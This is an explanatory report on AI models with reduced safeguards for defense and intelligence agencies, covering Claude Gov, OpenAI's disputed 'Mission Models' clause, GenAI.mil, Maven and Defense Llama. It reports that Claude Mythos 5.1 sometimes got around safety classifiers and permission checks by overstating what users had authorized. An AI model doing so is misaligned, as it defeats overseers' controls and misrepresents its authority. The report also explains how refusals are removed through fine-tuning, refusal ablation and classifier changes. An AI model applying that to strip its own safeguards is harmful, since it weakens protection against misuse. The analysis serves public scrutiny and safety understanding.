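# AI models with reduced safeguards for military and intelligence customers

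## What counts as a safeguard, and what it means to reduce one

Some AI developers supply defense and intelligence agencies with language models that decline fewer requests than the public versions, or that come with looser rules on use. Contractors get similar results with open-weight models, whose trained parameters (the weights) anyone can download, run and alter. Anthropic's *Claude Gov models for U.S. national security customers* (June 2025) advertises government versions of its Claude models that "refuse less when engaging with classified information". A contract document in The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (2026) describes "OpenAI Mission Models" with "minimal refusal rates", though OpenAI and the Pentagon deny that their signed contract contains the phrase.

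The Pentagon is the US Department of Defense, which the current administration calls the Department of War. It mostly wants frontier models, and it wants them on its classified networks. Harris and Cho's *US Federal Government And Anthropic* defines frontier models as the most advanced general-purpose models. Classified networks carry secret or top-secret material and are separate from the public internet. The three main US classification grades are confidential, secret and top secret, according to the German broadcaster DW. The Pentagon rates its networks by "Impact Level". Level 6 covers secret data, and Level 7 is "a semi-official term for the most highly classified systems", according to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon clears 8 tech firms to deploy their AI* (2026). In May 2026 the Pentagon approved eight companies' AI for both levels.

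People who argue about these arrangements use "safeguard" to mean quite different things. Live Science's *Anthropic collides with the Pentagon over AI safety* reports that OpenAI, Google and xAI agreed to "loosen safeguards" for the Pentagon's unclassified systems. In *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026), OpenAI accuses other labs of having "reduced or removed their safety guardrails". Anthropic used "safeguards" for two clauses it wanted in a contract. Contract clauses have little in common with a model's trained behavior, and a company can give up either one while keeping the other.

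### Where refusals come from

A developer makes a language model in two broad stages. In pretraining, the model predicts the next fragment of text across a very large collection of documents, and the training software adjusts the weights a little after each guess. The result can continue almost any text, including text about ambushes, but it becomes an assistant only in the second stage, post-training. Anthropic says it pretrained Claude Sonnet 5.5, released in September 2026, for language ability, then gave it "substantial post-training" towards the values in Claude's constitution, a document on how the model should behave.

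The usual post-training methods appear in *Trained on Harm, Still Refusing* (2026), a paper on defending models against harmful retraining. Instruction tuning trains a model on example requests paired with good replies. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare candidate replies and the developer trains the model to produce the kind they prefer. Direct Preference Optimization, a later method, uses a simpler procedure to train the model on such preferences. If the example replies to some type of request are refusals, or if the raters prefer refusals, the model learns to refuse that type of request without having a list of forbidden topics to look up.

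Safety training teaches a model a boundary between what it will and won't help with. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues at OpenAI write in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025) that developers traditionally taught models either to comply fully or to refuse, depending on the user's intent. They consider this brittle when the intent is unclear, and poorly suited to dual-use subjects such as biology or cybersecurity, where a harmless person and a dangerous one may ask the same thing. They instead train the model on whether its answer is safe, so that it can help at a high level and leave out the risky detail. The dual-use problem is acute for military questions because an analyst studying an insurgent group and a recruit to that group could ask the same question.

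The boundary is also fairly easy to move. Fine-tuning means further training of a finished model on a smaller set of examples, and cheap methods now let small teams do it. *Trained on Harm, Still Refusing* cites several studies in which even limited fine-tuning on harmful examples substantially weakened refusals. It also cites evidence that a model can still internally represent a request as harmful while answering it. If so, a model's knowledge, its recognition of harm and its refusals are partly separate, and a developer who wants it to answer more military questions may only have to change the refusals.

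### Four safeguards

**Trained refusals** are the habit just described. They are stored in the weights, so the developer controls them in a closed model, and anyone with a copy controls them in an open-weight one. Whoever controls them can loosen them by fine-tuning on compliant answers, by post-training without the refusal examples, or by making a direct edit to the weights that researchers call refusal ablation. An outsider who can query the model can detect the change by asking many questions and counting the refusals. FitzGerald, Bates and colleagues at EdgeRunner AI, a company that builds military models, did this for 31 public models in *Measuring and Eliminating Refusals in Military Large Language Models* (2026). They used 221 questions written by US Army veterans and separated flat refusals from deflections (a vague reply or a change of subject), admissions of ignorance and blank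 replies. The method is also sound for a model on a classified network, but the public can't use it there because outsiders have no access.

A blank reply probably comes from a **classifier**, a separate program that screens what goes into a model or comes out of it. The service's operator can adjust a classifier without retraining anything, for example by raising a threshold, dropping a topic or switching the screen off for one customer. FitzGerald and colleagues count blank replies separately because they presume that run-time guardrails cause them, and such guardrails are much easier to remove than the model's core behavior. Claude Sonnet 4.5 returned nothing for 12.8% of the veterans' questions.

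A classifier can trigger responses other than blocking. When the cybersecurity classifiers on Claude Fable 5, a public model from June 2026, flag a request, Anthropic has them pass it to an older and weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8. Some run-time measures may leave no visible sign. *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* (Willison, 2026) highlights a passage in which Anthropic says it limits the model's effectiveness on requests about building frontier models. A user making such a request would have trouble telling whether a weak answer was due to a safeguard or to the model's ordinary limits.

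**Usage terms** are the written rules, in a public policy or a negotiated contract, on what a customer may do. The developer sets them alone for ordinary users and negotiates them with a government. The developer and the government can agree to loosen them without changing the model's behavior. The two clauses Anthropic wanted, which excluded fully autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance of Americans, were usage terms. Outsiders can see such changes only if the parties publish them or a court orders their release. The Intercept obtained its documents through a lawsuit, and the Pentagon had blacked out all the text under the heading on "Mission Models" in the contract update of February 27, 2026.

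**Monitoring** happens after use. The developer searches past activity for accounts that show a pattern of abuse, and can then restrict them. Anthropic distinguishes its real-time classifiers, which block, from more powerful offline ones that search for jailbreaks, which are prompting tricks for getting around refusals. Monitoring depends on where the model runs. Axios reported in *Anthropic* (2026) that the company said in an April 2026 court filing that it has no visibility into Claude and no "kill switch" once the Pentagon has deployed it. By contrast, OpenAI says its own classified work uses a cloud-only deployment, with classifiers that OpenAI runs and updates and security-cleared OpenAI staff in the loop.

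Both accounts may be accurate, since the deployments differ, but each was convenient for the company that gave it. Anthropic was contesting a Pentagon decision to label it a supply-chain risk, and its account helped because a developer that cannot reach its model cannot sabotage it. OpenAI was defending an unpopular deal. Nobody outside can inspect either system. The rules on what vendors must tell government buyers also have a gap. A White House budget office memo of December 2025 may require a vendor reselling someone else's model to tell a federal agency about the classifiers, fine-tuning and filters it has added. But the memo exempts national security systems, according to The Vanguard USA's *Pentagon issues AI contract templates for unbiased LLM rules*, and only encourages agencies to apply it to them where practicable.

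### One request, two models

Suppose an army analyst asks how a particular insurgent group plans its ambushes, who makes the decisions, and what a patrol might notice beforehand. The request is ordinary for her job. FitzGerald and colleagues point out that soldiers often have to understand terrorist tactics to defend against them.

If she uses a public model, she accepted its usage terms when she opened the account, and asking about an enemy's habits probably doesn't breach them. A classifier may then check her question. The extra screening in current Claude models concentrates on biology and cybersecurity, so her question would likely pass, although the blank replies in the EdgeRunner test suggest that some military questions do trigger some kind of filter.

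The model's own training is the more likely obstacle. The analyst might get a refusal, or a few paragraphs about insurgency in general. Among the models tested on the veterans' questions, DeepSeek R1 answered the most (66.7%) and GPT-5 Nano the fewest (1.5%), while GPT-5.2 answered 4.2%. The veterans picked questions that a model might consider unsafe, so the rates for everyday military work would be higher, and developers have since replaced many of these models. If the analyst does get answers and keeps asking for weeks, monitoring could flag her account. A long run of questions about ambushes looks much the same whether the person wants to prevent one or stage one, and the developer has no good way to check who she is.

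She might instead use a government variant, a version that the developer has trained, configured or licensed for defense customers, on a classified network. The contract permits lawful military use. The classifiers might be off, narrower, or still fully on if the deployment resembles the one OpenAI describes. If the developer has trained this model to refuse less on military subjects, it answers her question directly. Her agency holds the logs, and the developer may never see them.

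The case for such a variant is that the agency can check who is asking better than the public model, which has to infer intent from one sentence. The agency has vetted the analyst, given her a clearance and put her name on every query. These checks do much less to control what users ask for. A cleared user with a bad purpose gets the same direct answer, and so does one whose superior has given an unlawful order. A refusal would have been one more obstacle in those situations, and without it only the agency's own supervision remains.

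### Hard cases

"Reduced safeguards" can describe each of the products below, compared with an ordinary public model.

| Product | Trained refusals | Classifiers | Usage terms | Developer's monitoring |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Gov, reading a classified document | Fewer, at least for classified material | Not public | Looser | None once deployed, by Anthropic's account |
| An unchanged model sold for "all lawful purposes" | Same | Same | Wider | Depends on the network |
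| Claude Mythos 5.1 | Same weights as the public version | Relaxed for vetted customers | Not the difference | Not the difference |
| A helpful-only model | Absent | A separate decision | A separate decision | A separate decision |

When a member of the public pastes a file with a secrecy marking into a chatbot, the marking suggests a leak, and it is reasonable for the model to decline to work on it. On a network where every file carries a marking, a model that does this is useless. Removing the behavior for that customer corrects an error and doesn't make the model more willing to help with, say, a chemical weapon. Anthropic probably changed more than this in Claude Gov, though. According to the reporter Akash Sriram's summary of the company's lawsuit against the government, Anthropic says it loosened many of its standard restrictions for national security work. The company also says that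 these models went through the same rigorous safety testing as its others, but its announcement gives no results.

Widening the usage terms without changing the model has nearly the reverse effect, giving the analyst permission but no additional answers. If her agency had licensed the public version of GPT-5.2 under a clause allowing "all lawful purposes", the model would still have refused about 95 in 100 questions like the veterans'. A military buyer therefore has an obvious reason to ask for fewer refusals as well as broader terms. For the same reason, a contract for lawful use is not evidence that a model was altered. The May 2026 agreements provide for deployment "for lawful operational use", according to a Pentagon statement quoted by DefenseScoop (2026), but this wording doesn't show whether any of the eight companies changed a model. OpenAI, whose contract uses the "all lawful purposes"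 wording, says that it supplies no "guardrails off" or "non-safety trained" models under it.

The third row shows that even one company can use these terms inconsistently. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 presents them as one model with identical weights. Fable is available to everyone, while Mythos is limited to vetted individuals and organizations. Mythos has relaxed biology screening, and its cybersecurity screening is to be relaxed later. Anthropic writes in one place that Mythos has "more permissive safeguards" and in another that it has "no safeguards". It also reports that Mythos refuses malicious coding and computer-use requests at rates comparable to recent Claude models, so "no safeguards" can't be literally true and must mean something like "without the added screening". Switching off a classifier can still give a customer a much more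 capable tool without changing the model's weights. In cybersecurity, the earlier Fable 5 performed at about the level of Opus 4.8 with its classifiers on, while Mythos 5, without them, scored far higher.

The furthest reduction is a helpful-only model, which Zhao and Dong (2025), in *Jinx*, define as a model trained without safety constraints that never refuses a query. They say that leading companies widely use such models internally for red teaming (deliberate attempts to make a system misbehave) and as a baseline for comparison. If a safety-trained model gives the same harmful output as the helpful-only one, its safety training has failed on that query. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) describes how researchers made a helpful-only version of OpenAI's GPT-4o. They removed safety-related requests with refusals from the post-training data, then trained the model against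 a reward model, an automatic grader, to answer every query. Zhao and Dong built their helpful-only model from open-weight models and report that it kept its reasoning ability.

No military customer obviously needs a helpful-only model, which would refuse nothing. FitzGerald and colleagues want zero refusals on military questions, and they argue for post-training from the ground up to get there. But they would drop only the behaviors that stop a soldier from carrying out a mission, and keep those that guard against harassment, the exposure of personal information and unlawful impersonation. Sorting behaviors into these two groups is harder than it sounds, but a model built this way would still refuse quite a lot.

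### Refusing is not the same as being aligned

A model is misaligned when it pursues aims or behaves in ways that its developers and users did not intend. This is different from whether it refuses requests. A model could decline every question about violence and still secretly falsify a supply report. Another could accurately tell an analyst everything it knows about ambushes and do nothing she hadn't asked for. The second model is more useful to her and, by this definition, better aligned.

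The GPT-4o experiment gives this some support. The helpful-only version scored 7% on the researchers' misalignment test because it behaved badly in a few narrow areas, such as suggesting suicide to a vulnerable user, but it showed no general misalignment across the questions. The researchers then fine-tuned it and a safety-trained counterpart on datasets of incorrect answers. Both developed high degrees of emergent misalignment, meaning broad bad behavior that follows training on narrow bad examples. Earlier training to refuse neither meaningfully increased nor reduced the effect. The experiment covered one model family in 2025, and a questionnaire is a less demanding test than weeks of autonomous work, so it would be rash to assume that every government variant behaves as well.

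Mythos 5.1 refuses malicious requests about as often as related models, but refusal training did not stop it from working around other safeguards without permission. In fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions, Anthropic found it getting around safety classifiers or broken permission checks, sometimes by overstating what the user had authorized. Anthropic concludes that it did so to finish the user's task and had no independent goal.

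The two ideas are hard to separate in practice because the tests mix them. Anthropic's alignment assessment looks at how readily a model cooperates with human misuse as well as whether it deceives people or ignores constraints. A model that a developer has deliberately trained to comply will look worse on misuse, partly as a direct result of that training. If a military model is reported to be more misaligned than the public one, it matters which questions accounted for the difference.

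Proliferation, the spread of a dangerous capability to people or states that did not have it, is a separate concern that good alignment doesn't address. Anthropic judges that Mythos 5.1 could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background synthesize a known chemical or biological weapon. Refusals or classifiers can block that help. Without either, a model that faithfully follows its user's instructions would also follow those of someone who stole it.

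## The closed models that developers supply to defense and intelligence agencies

Claude Gov is the only product of this kind that outsiders can describe in some detail, mostly because of a lawsuit. Anthropic's announcement in June 2025 consisted of a few bullet points and a contact address for its sales team. After the Pentagon labeled the company a supply-chain risk in early 2026, Anthropic sued, and the court papers included details of how the models ran. The companies that have since replaced Anthropic, including OpenAI and xAI, have published much less.

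### Claude Gov

American defense and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024. The Pentagon gained access to Claude Gov through the platforms of Anthropic's partners in March 2025, three months before Anthropic announced it. These dates come from *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), in which Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California sets out the undisputed facts and also describes what happened to the safeguards.

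Claude Gov has only a limited monitor in place of the public version's real-time classifiers. The monitor scores prompts for risk, but it can't block anything or change the model's behavior, and Anthropic can't see the scores. The agency or the partner hosting the model presumably can see them, though Lin doesn't say who reads them.

The usage terms were also looser. By January 2026, the policy for the Pentagon's platform partners allowed analysis of foreign intelligence, offensive cyber operations and some intelligence collection, but still prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. Anthropic could not technically enforce these limits or directly see how the Pentagon used the model.

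Least is known about trained refusals. Anthropic promised fewer of them on classified information, but it hasn't published how often Claude Gov refuses, on which subjects, or how it changed the model to reduce refusals. The terms would have allowed an officer to use the model to plan an offensive cyber operation, and no classifier would have stopped her, but whether the model would have helped is unknown. Anthropic also advertised better handling of intelligence documents, cybersecurity data, and the languages and dialects that matter to national security. An agency might therefore have wanted Claude Gov even if it refused as often as the public version.

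Nearly all of this is Anthropic's own account, since Lin relied mostly on the company's filings. But the government could check that account and had good reason to attack it, so its concessions are much better evidence than Anthropic's own statements. The government's case had rested on the claim that Anthropic could tamper with a model after delivery, but it backed away from that claim in Lin's court. *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), a summary by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, reports that the government also abandoned the claim in a second case, before the federal appeals court in Washington.

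The claim that Claude Gov had the same safety testing as other Claude models is weaker, because models can take the same tests and get different results. According to Anthropic's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026), the testing also left out the two uses that the company prohibited. It's reasonable not to test a product for uses the customer has promised to avoid, but this is less reassuring when the developer can't see whether the customer keeps the promise.

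Agencies want special versions of models because the ordinary ones can refuse their prompts. This happened in 2025 at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), which was using the commercial version of Claude. The district court doesn't say what the prompts were, but a disease agency has to ask about dangerous pathogens, a subject that developers train public models to handle cautiously. Anthropic worked with its partners and the government to make the model usable for the CDC's mission. So the company has loosened a safeguard for a civilian agency as well, though it isn't public which one.

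When the appeals court upheld one of the two supply-chain designations against Anthropic in September 2026, it cited tasks that the model had supposedly refused, even though Anthropic had since resolved the problems, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer. Any company that sells to the Pentagon now has a reason to cut refusals, even if its contract doesn't require it.

### The contracts of July 2025

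In July 2025 the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office signed two-year prototype contracts with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, each worth up to $200 million. How much the Pentagon has paid is not public. The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* is based on more than 400 pages of these contracts and their amendments, many of them heavily redacted.

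The Pentagon bought advice as well as software. The companies agreed to provide their best language models, brief officials on how those models performed, and send engineers and policy experts to tabletop exercises, which are simulated crises that participants talk through. Google was also to report on how adversaries use AI. All four companies were to forecast the risks of their own future models. Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former OpenAI safety engineer, calls this forecasting a conflict of interest.

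The Pentagon could also give the companies test datasets for military uses and briefings on its missions and the threats it faces. All four contracts provide for "iterative refinement of frontier AI models" in areas such as intelligence analysis, cybersecurity and autonomous systems. A developer with the Pentagon's test questions has most of what it needs to find where its model refuses and train it not to, but it could equally use them to improve the model's knowledge of military acronyms. The contracts show that the Pentagon paid for adapted models, but not which safeguards, if any, the adaptation changed. Later amendments added more deliverables, and the government blacked out their descriptions.

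### The "Mission Models" clause

One of those amendments contains the plainest written request for a model that rarely refuses. The Intercept requested the contracts under the Freedom of Information Act, the US law on public access to government records, and then sued to get them. It asked only for final, signed documents and told the Pentagon to leave out drafts. The papers it received included a version of the OpenAI contract numbered P00003, which expanded the 2025 deal.

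A list of what OpenAI had to deliver included "Testing, Evaluation, and Refinement of OpenAI Mission Models" for "national security problem sets". The definition that followed described Mission Models as OpenAI models designed for national security that "have minimal refusal rates". The papers don't explain what the problem sets were or which requests the models should stop refusing. None of the documents carried a draft marking. A separate document, which OpenAI and the government signed on February 6, 2026, indicates that OpenAI agreed that day to an expanded P00003.

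The Intercept asked whether the text with the clause was the final one. A Justice Department lawyer representing the Pentagon said it was the signed and executed contract. Hours later, after the reporters had also contacted OpenAI, the lawyer told them to disregard that answer because the Pentagon needed more time to investigate. Trevor Tiedeman, a special assistant to the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, then suggested the document may have been a draft, but he wasn't sure what it was or why the Pentagon had released it. He promised a full explanation and then stopped replying. Days later the lawyer said the document "was not the final version" and that the "correct document" would follow, but gave no date. No corrected version seems to have come out since.

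OpenAI says that the Pentagon proposed the language in an earlier draft, that OpenAI rejected it, and that the signed contract doesn't include it. A Pentagon spokesman said the phrase isn't in any active contract with the company. The blacked-out section in the February 27 update, which covers classified networks, has the same heading.

OpenAI says it turned down the Pentagon's request for a model with minimal refusals, which confirms that the Pentagon asked for one. Mission Models also seem to have remained in some form after the draft, since the later contract has a section on them. The hidden text could define them by some other measure of refusals, by a list of permitted subjects, or by something unrelated to refusals. Both denials concern the contract's wording, and neither spokesman denied that OpenAI supplies a model trained to refuse less.

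The February 6 signature casts some doubt on OpenAI's account but doesn't refute it. The signature is on a separate document, and two texts can easily carry the same version number during negotiations. A clerical mix-up is plausible in a release of several hundred pages, though less so after the government's own lawyer had confirmed the document. None of the papers shows that OpenAI built or delivered such a model.

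Khlaaf thinks "minimal refusal" probably means "little or no safeguards", but that reads too much into the phrase, because a model can have few trained refusals and still run behind an active classifier. When OpenAI announced the February deal, it said it would keep full discretion over its safety measures and wouldn't put models on edge devices (computers in the field, such as a drone's), according to Outlook Business' *OpenAI Signs AI Deal with Pentagon, Secures 'Safety Stack' that Anthropic Couldn't*. OpenAI could keep those promises and still give the Pentagon most of what the draft asked for by running a safety-trained model with very few refusals on military subjects in its own cloud, behind its own classifiers.

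### GenAI.mil

Most Pentagon staff access these companies' models through GenAI.mil, an unclassified platform. The Pentagon launched it in December 2025 for more than 3 million service members, civilian employees and contractors, with Google's Gemini for Government as the first product. Officials said that Claude, ChatGPT and Grok would follow. Claude was never added, because the Pentagon wanted Anthropic to drop its last usage restrictions first. Vincent (2026) reported in *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal* that OpenAI's ChatGPT Mil and xAI's Grok joined on August 31, 2026.

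The Pentagon describes its versions of ChatGPT and Grok as ordinary tools, although their names and publicity suggest special models. *The Pentagon is giving 3 million military and civilian workers access* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026), for example, repeats the official phrase "warfighter needs". The Pentagon promised "a familiar commercial experience" for unclassified planning, policy, logistics and administration, and a person familiar with OpenAI's work gave Vincent the example of filling in travel forms. TechRadar's *Pentagon rolls out ChatGPT and Grok built for 'warfighter needs'* similarly describes Grok for Government as a source of "immediate productivity gains". Filling in travel forms doesn't require a model with fewer refusals, and neither the Pentagon nor the companies have said that these versions refuse less.

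Security approval also doesn't show whether a model's safeguards have been reduced. *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today* (Tucker, 2026) reports that ChatGPT Mil went through months of security testing. All three products have cleared Impact Level 5, the Pentagon's highest rating for sensitive unclassified data. An Impact Level describes how safely a computing environment stores and processes information, so a model could pass at Level 5 with all of its refusals intact or none of them.

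The usage terms are probably broader than those for the public. On January 9, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth instructed that every Pentagon contract for AI services include an "any lawful use" provision, according to the district court. If officials have followed the instruction, the provision covers Gemini, ChatGPT Mil and Grok, and usage terms would be the one safeguard that has very likely changed for all three.

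DefenseScoop's *DOD expands its classified AI work with 8 companies* reports that by May 2026 more than 1.3 million people had used the GenAI.mil platform and had entered tens of millions of prompts, or perhaps a few dozen each over five months. The Pentagon also claimed that users had deployed hundreds of thousands of agents, which are programs that use a model to carry out multistep tasks. Yet an official told Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, that "I can't build agents" on the platform. The Pentagon and the official probably meant different things by "agents". The same official pays for Claude at home and estimates that 20 minutes with it there replaces four hours on government systems. For this user, the missing functions seem to matter more than any refusals.

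### Replacing Claude on the classified networks

In March 2026 Claude was reportedly the only frontier model on the Pentagon's classified systems, as Anthropic noted in its complaint. Much of the Pentagon's use of Claude ran through Maven Smart System, a platform for organizing intelligence and other data operated by the defense software company Palantir. Analysts used Maven to sort satellite images and drone footage. According to a BBC report that MyJoyOnline reprinted as *Pentagon stops using Anthropic AI tools after blacklisting company, BBC told*, they then fed the data into Claude and other language models for tasks such as identifying potential targets, and officials often used the technology to compile one-page briefs for their superiors.

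To avoid depending on one supplier, the Pentagon announced agreements on May 1 with eight companies to deploy AI on its secret and top-secret networks: SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle. Not all eight signed on to supply language models. Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, described the group as a mix of open-source providers, companies with proprietary models, and infrastructure companies such as Microsoft and Amazon. SpaceX presumably signed for Grok, since xAI isn't on the list and Grok has since appeared on classified systems. DefenseScoop could not establish whether all eight already had full authorization to operate on those networks, and the Pentagon didn't answer its questions, so the announcement is evidence of the Pentagon's plans but doesn't establish which systems were already running.

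Removing Claude took longer than planned. Hegseth set a six-month deadline on February 27, one day before the United States and Israel attacked Iran. In mid-March the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, Cameron Stanley, said it would take more than a month even to start moving off the Anthropic products then used in the Iran operations, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026). The deadline passed in late August. On September 10 Michael said the transition was about 90% complete and that he expected it to be finished by the end of the month.

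On October 5 the Pentagon told the BBC that it "has ceased the use of Anthropic products". It told the trade publication MeriTalk the same thing (*DOD Halts Use of Anthropic AI*). But several people familiar with the matter told the BBC that the department was still using Claude the week before, for research, intelligence gathering and military operations against Iran. They also said that Claude was embedded in Maven, whereas Michael had told Vincent in September that all the Maven work had moved "months ago".

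Both accounts may be partly right. Maven has many users and much connected software, so Claude could still be running in parts of the system after the main functions were moved off it. Michael was in a position to know, but he also had an interest in defending the deadline. The BBC's sources included former officials and contractors, some of whom may have been describing what they had seen weeks earlier. The change was clearly slow, which fits the view of Lauren Kahn, a former defense official at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, that such models "are not just plug and play".

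A later remark makes the October statement look less absolute. On November 20, a CNBC interviewer asked Michael whether the Pentagon was using Claude. Freedom Bunker's *"Definitely" A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), a partisan site's write-up of the interview, reports that he answered "Not for sort of war activities", and added supply-chain work and the things that Anthropic refuses to do. This may just be loose wording on live television, but it may also leave room for Claude Mythos, Anthropic's most capable line in cybersecurity. In May, Michael had described Mythos as a separate matter for the whole government, and one of the BBC's sources said that Pentagon staff used Mythos models throughout the dispute. The October statement also covers only the Pentagon, which doesn't run the CIA or several of the other intelligence agencies.

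OpenAI's and xAI's models have taken over at least part of the work. Michael said that Maven's users like the newer versions of ChatGPT "a lot better than Anthropic" and find Grok much faster than either. He was arguing for a change that his own department had forced, so his praise is weak evidence of the models' quality, but it does indicate that both are used on Maven. Google also has a classified agreement, but the extent to which its models are used on those networks isn't public.

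When The Intercept asked the consumer version of ChatGPT to help prioritize targets for drone strikes, it declined. If ChatGPT on Maven now does what Claude did there, including picking out possible targets, OpenAI may have trained that version to refuse less. Maven's software may instead break the work into steps that no model would refuse, such as labeling vehicles in a photograph rather than ranking people to bomb. Standing instructions that identify the model's users could also be enough. Because any of these could explain the difference, the evidence that OpenAI altered refusals in its classified models is only circumstantial.

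The Pentagon has given up Claude Gov, the military model the public knows most about, and adopted models the public knows much less about. A judge has described Claude Gov's screening, monitoring and terms, whereas the only public information about Grok on the classified networks is Michael's opinion that it is fast.

No developer outside the United States seems to have announced a closed model that refuses less for its country's armed forces, although military secrecy could easily hide one. Some US allies use Maven to share intelligence with the American government, according to the BBC's report, so their analysts may have had some contact with American models. The extent of any contact isn't public.

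### Restricted versions for civilian customers

Developers also sell less restricted versions of their models to customers with no military connection. Anthropic sells Claude Mythos 5.1, a version of Fable 5.1, to vetted customers. OpenAI is moving toward a similar arrangement with GPT-6 Astra, its flagship model from September 2026. The public version of Astra refuses advanced cybersecurity requests, but OpenAI says in its launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, it plans to expand access and introduce less restrictive cyber safeguards through a program called Daybreak.

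Like Claude Gov, these arrangements rely on vetting the customer, but they work differently. With Mythos, Anthropic relaxes a classifier without changing the model, so it can reverse the change if it finds that it should not have approved a customer. It also still monitors how the model behaves in use and has published a system card with test results, neither of which it did with Claude Gov. OpenAI has given less detail about what Daybreak customers will get, and "less restrictive safeguards" could mean a relaxed classifier, a retrained model or both.

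The Mythos approach would suit some government work. An agency that wants to find flaws in its own software could use the same model that a vetted bank uses, with the same screening relaxed, so nobody would have to train a special version. The approach would be less useful to the analyst with a question about ambushes, who needs either a differently trained model or software that rephrases the question for the model.

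The table rates each claim by who made it and by whether anyone with access and a reason to object has let it stand.

| Offering | Safeguard changed | Source | Confidence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Gov: terms, screening and monitoring | Looser terms; a monitor that can't block; no view of use for Anthropic | District court | High: the government did not dispute it |
| Claude Gov: refusals | Fewer, at least on classified material | Anthropic | Medium: the company's claim, without figures |
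| "OpenAI Mission Models" | Trained refusals, at the Pentagon's request | The Intercept | High that the Pentagon asked; low that OpenAI delivered |
| ChatGPT and Grok on Maven | Lawful-use terms; refusals unknown | Vincent | High that both run there; low on any change to refusals |
| Gemini, ChatGPT Mil and Grok on GenAI.mil | Probably usage terms only | District court, Vincent | Medium on terms; low on everything else |
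| The eight agreements of May 2026 | Usage terms | DefenseScoop | High on terms; they don't show that any model changed |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | Classifiers, for vetted customers | Anthropic's system card | High: detailed, though the company's own account |
| GPT-6 Astra through Daybreak | Cyber safeguards, by a method OpenAI hasn't specified | OpenAI's launch announcement | Medium: a stated plan |

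## Military versions of open-weight models, and what removing refusals costs

If a model's weights are public, a contractor can make a military version without the developer's help. The contractor downloads the model, trains it further on military material and runs it on computers that the customer controls. It then decides how much the model refuses and whether to add a classifier. The original developer still writes the usage terms but can do little to check whether anyone follows them.

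### Meta's exception

Meta's Llama models were the first prominent case. The *Acceptable Use Policy* for Llama 3 prohibits uses related to "Military, warfare, nuclear industries or applications, espionage". On November 4, 2024, Meta announced that US defense and national security agencies and their contractors could use Llama anyway. Most of the examples in *Open Source AI Can Help America Lead in AI* (Clegg, 2024) were routine. Oracle was using Llama to summarize aircraft maintenance documents, and Lockheed Martin was using it to write code and analyze data. But the defense contractor Scale AI was fine-tuning it to help plan operations and identify adversaries' weaknesses.

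Meta left the general rule in place. Deccan Herald called the move an exception to the policy, and the Llama 3 policy still contained the ban in August 2026. According to Meta's *Troubleshooting & FAQ*, other agencies and companies that want to use Llama for a prohibited purpose can write to Meta, which considers requests case by case. The same page says that Meta can't see a model's inputs or outputs once someone else has downloaded it. Meta therefore knows little about how its military users use Llama beyond what they say they will do with it.

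Meta has since widened the exception. It added Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom in late 2024, then France, Germany, Italy, Japan, South Korea, and the institutions of NATO and the European Union in September 2025. Kaplan (2025) announced the September additions in *Strengthening US National Security by Making Llama Available to Key Allies*, and pointed out that governments can fine-tune Llama on their own sensitive data and run it at various levels of classification. An allied defense ministry could therefore build a model that rarely refuses requests, and could do so without telling the public, and perhaps without telling Meta exactly what it had changed.

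Meta's permission matters mainly to organizations that want to stay on good terms with Meta. Meyer (2024) notes in *Meta’s military push is as much about the battle for open-source AI* that researchers linked to China's military had already built a tool on an older Llama model without that permission.

### Defense Llama

Scale AI's *Defense Llama* (2024), published on the same day as Meta's exception, announces a version of Llama 3 for American national security users. The model is available only through Donovan, Scale's platform for government networks. Scale says it trained the model on military doctrine, international humanitarian law, and policies meant to match the Pentagon's guidelines for armed conflict and its ethical principles for AI. In the announcement, Scale calls this dataset vast but doesn't give its size or contents. Scale advertises the model for planning military or intelligence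 operations and understanding an adversary's vulnerabilities. In its example, a planner asks how an enemy might attack an American base in order to prepare for it.

The announcement doesn't mention refusals, but Dan Tadross, then Scale's head of federal delivery, discussed them in DefenseScoop's *Scale AI unveils ‘Defense Llama’ large language model for national security users*. Scale had been testing language models with military users, and the models kept refusing to answer questions about warfare, even on secure networks where every user had approval. If an officer is working through an exercise and the model recommends a diplomatic solution, Tadross said, "You slam the laptop closed". Scale tried to minimize such replies through instruction tuning, then used human feedback to give the model the sober tone of an intelligence report.

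Tadross showed the reporter Defense Llama alongside an unnamed commercial model. When he asked what tactics Iran had used against coalition forces, the commercial model refused to answer. Defense Llama wrote several paragraphs about missiles, cyber operations, intelligence gathering, terrorist groups and naval forces. There was little reason to refuse, since journalists and historians write about the same things. But two or three questions chosen by the seller can't show how often a model refuses, and Scale doesn't seem to have published a refusal rate.

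Another of Scale's examples, an image on the product's home page, showed a user asking which guided bombs an F-35B could use to destroy a reinforced concrete building while minimizing collateral damage. Defense Llama suggested three, weighing between 500 and 2,000 pounds. The Intercept showed the exchange to munitions and targeting experts, who all thought the answer was so flawed that it was useless. Trevor Ball, a former Army bomb disposal technician, found mistakes in how it identified the weapons. Wes Bryant, a retired Air Force targeting officer, said that anyone who proposed using such a tool to choose bombs would be "laughed out of the room". N.R. Jenzen-Jones, director of Armament Research Services, thought the answer would be more dangerous if a nonspecialist used it, because they would be less likely to question the technical errors.

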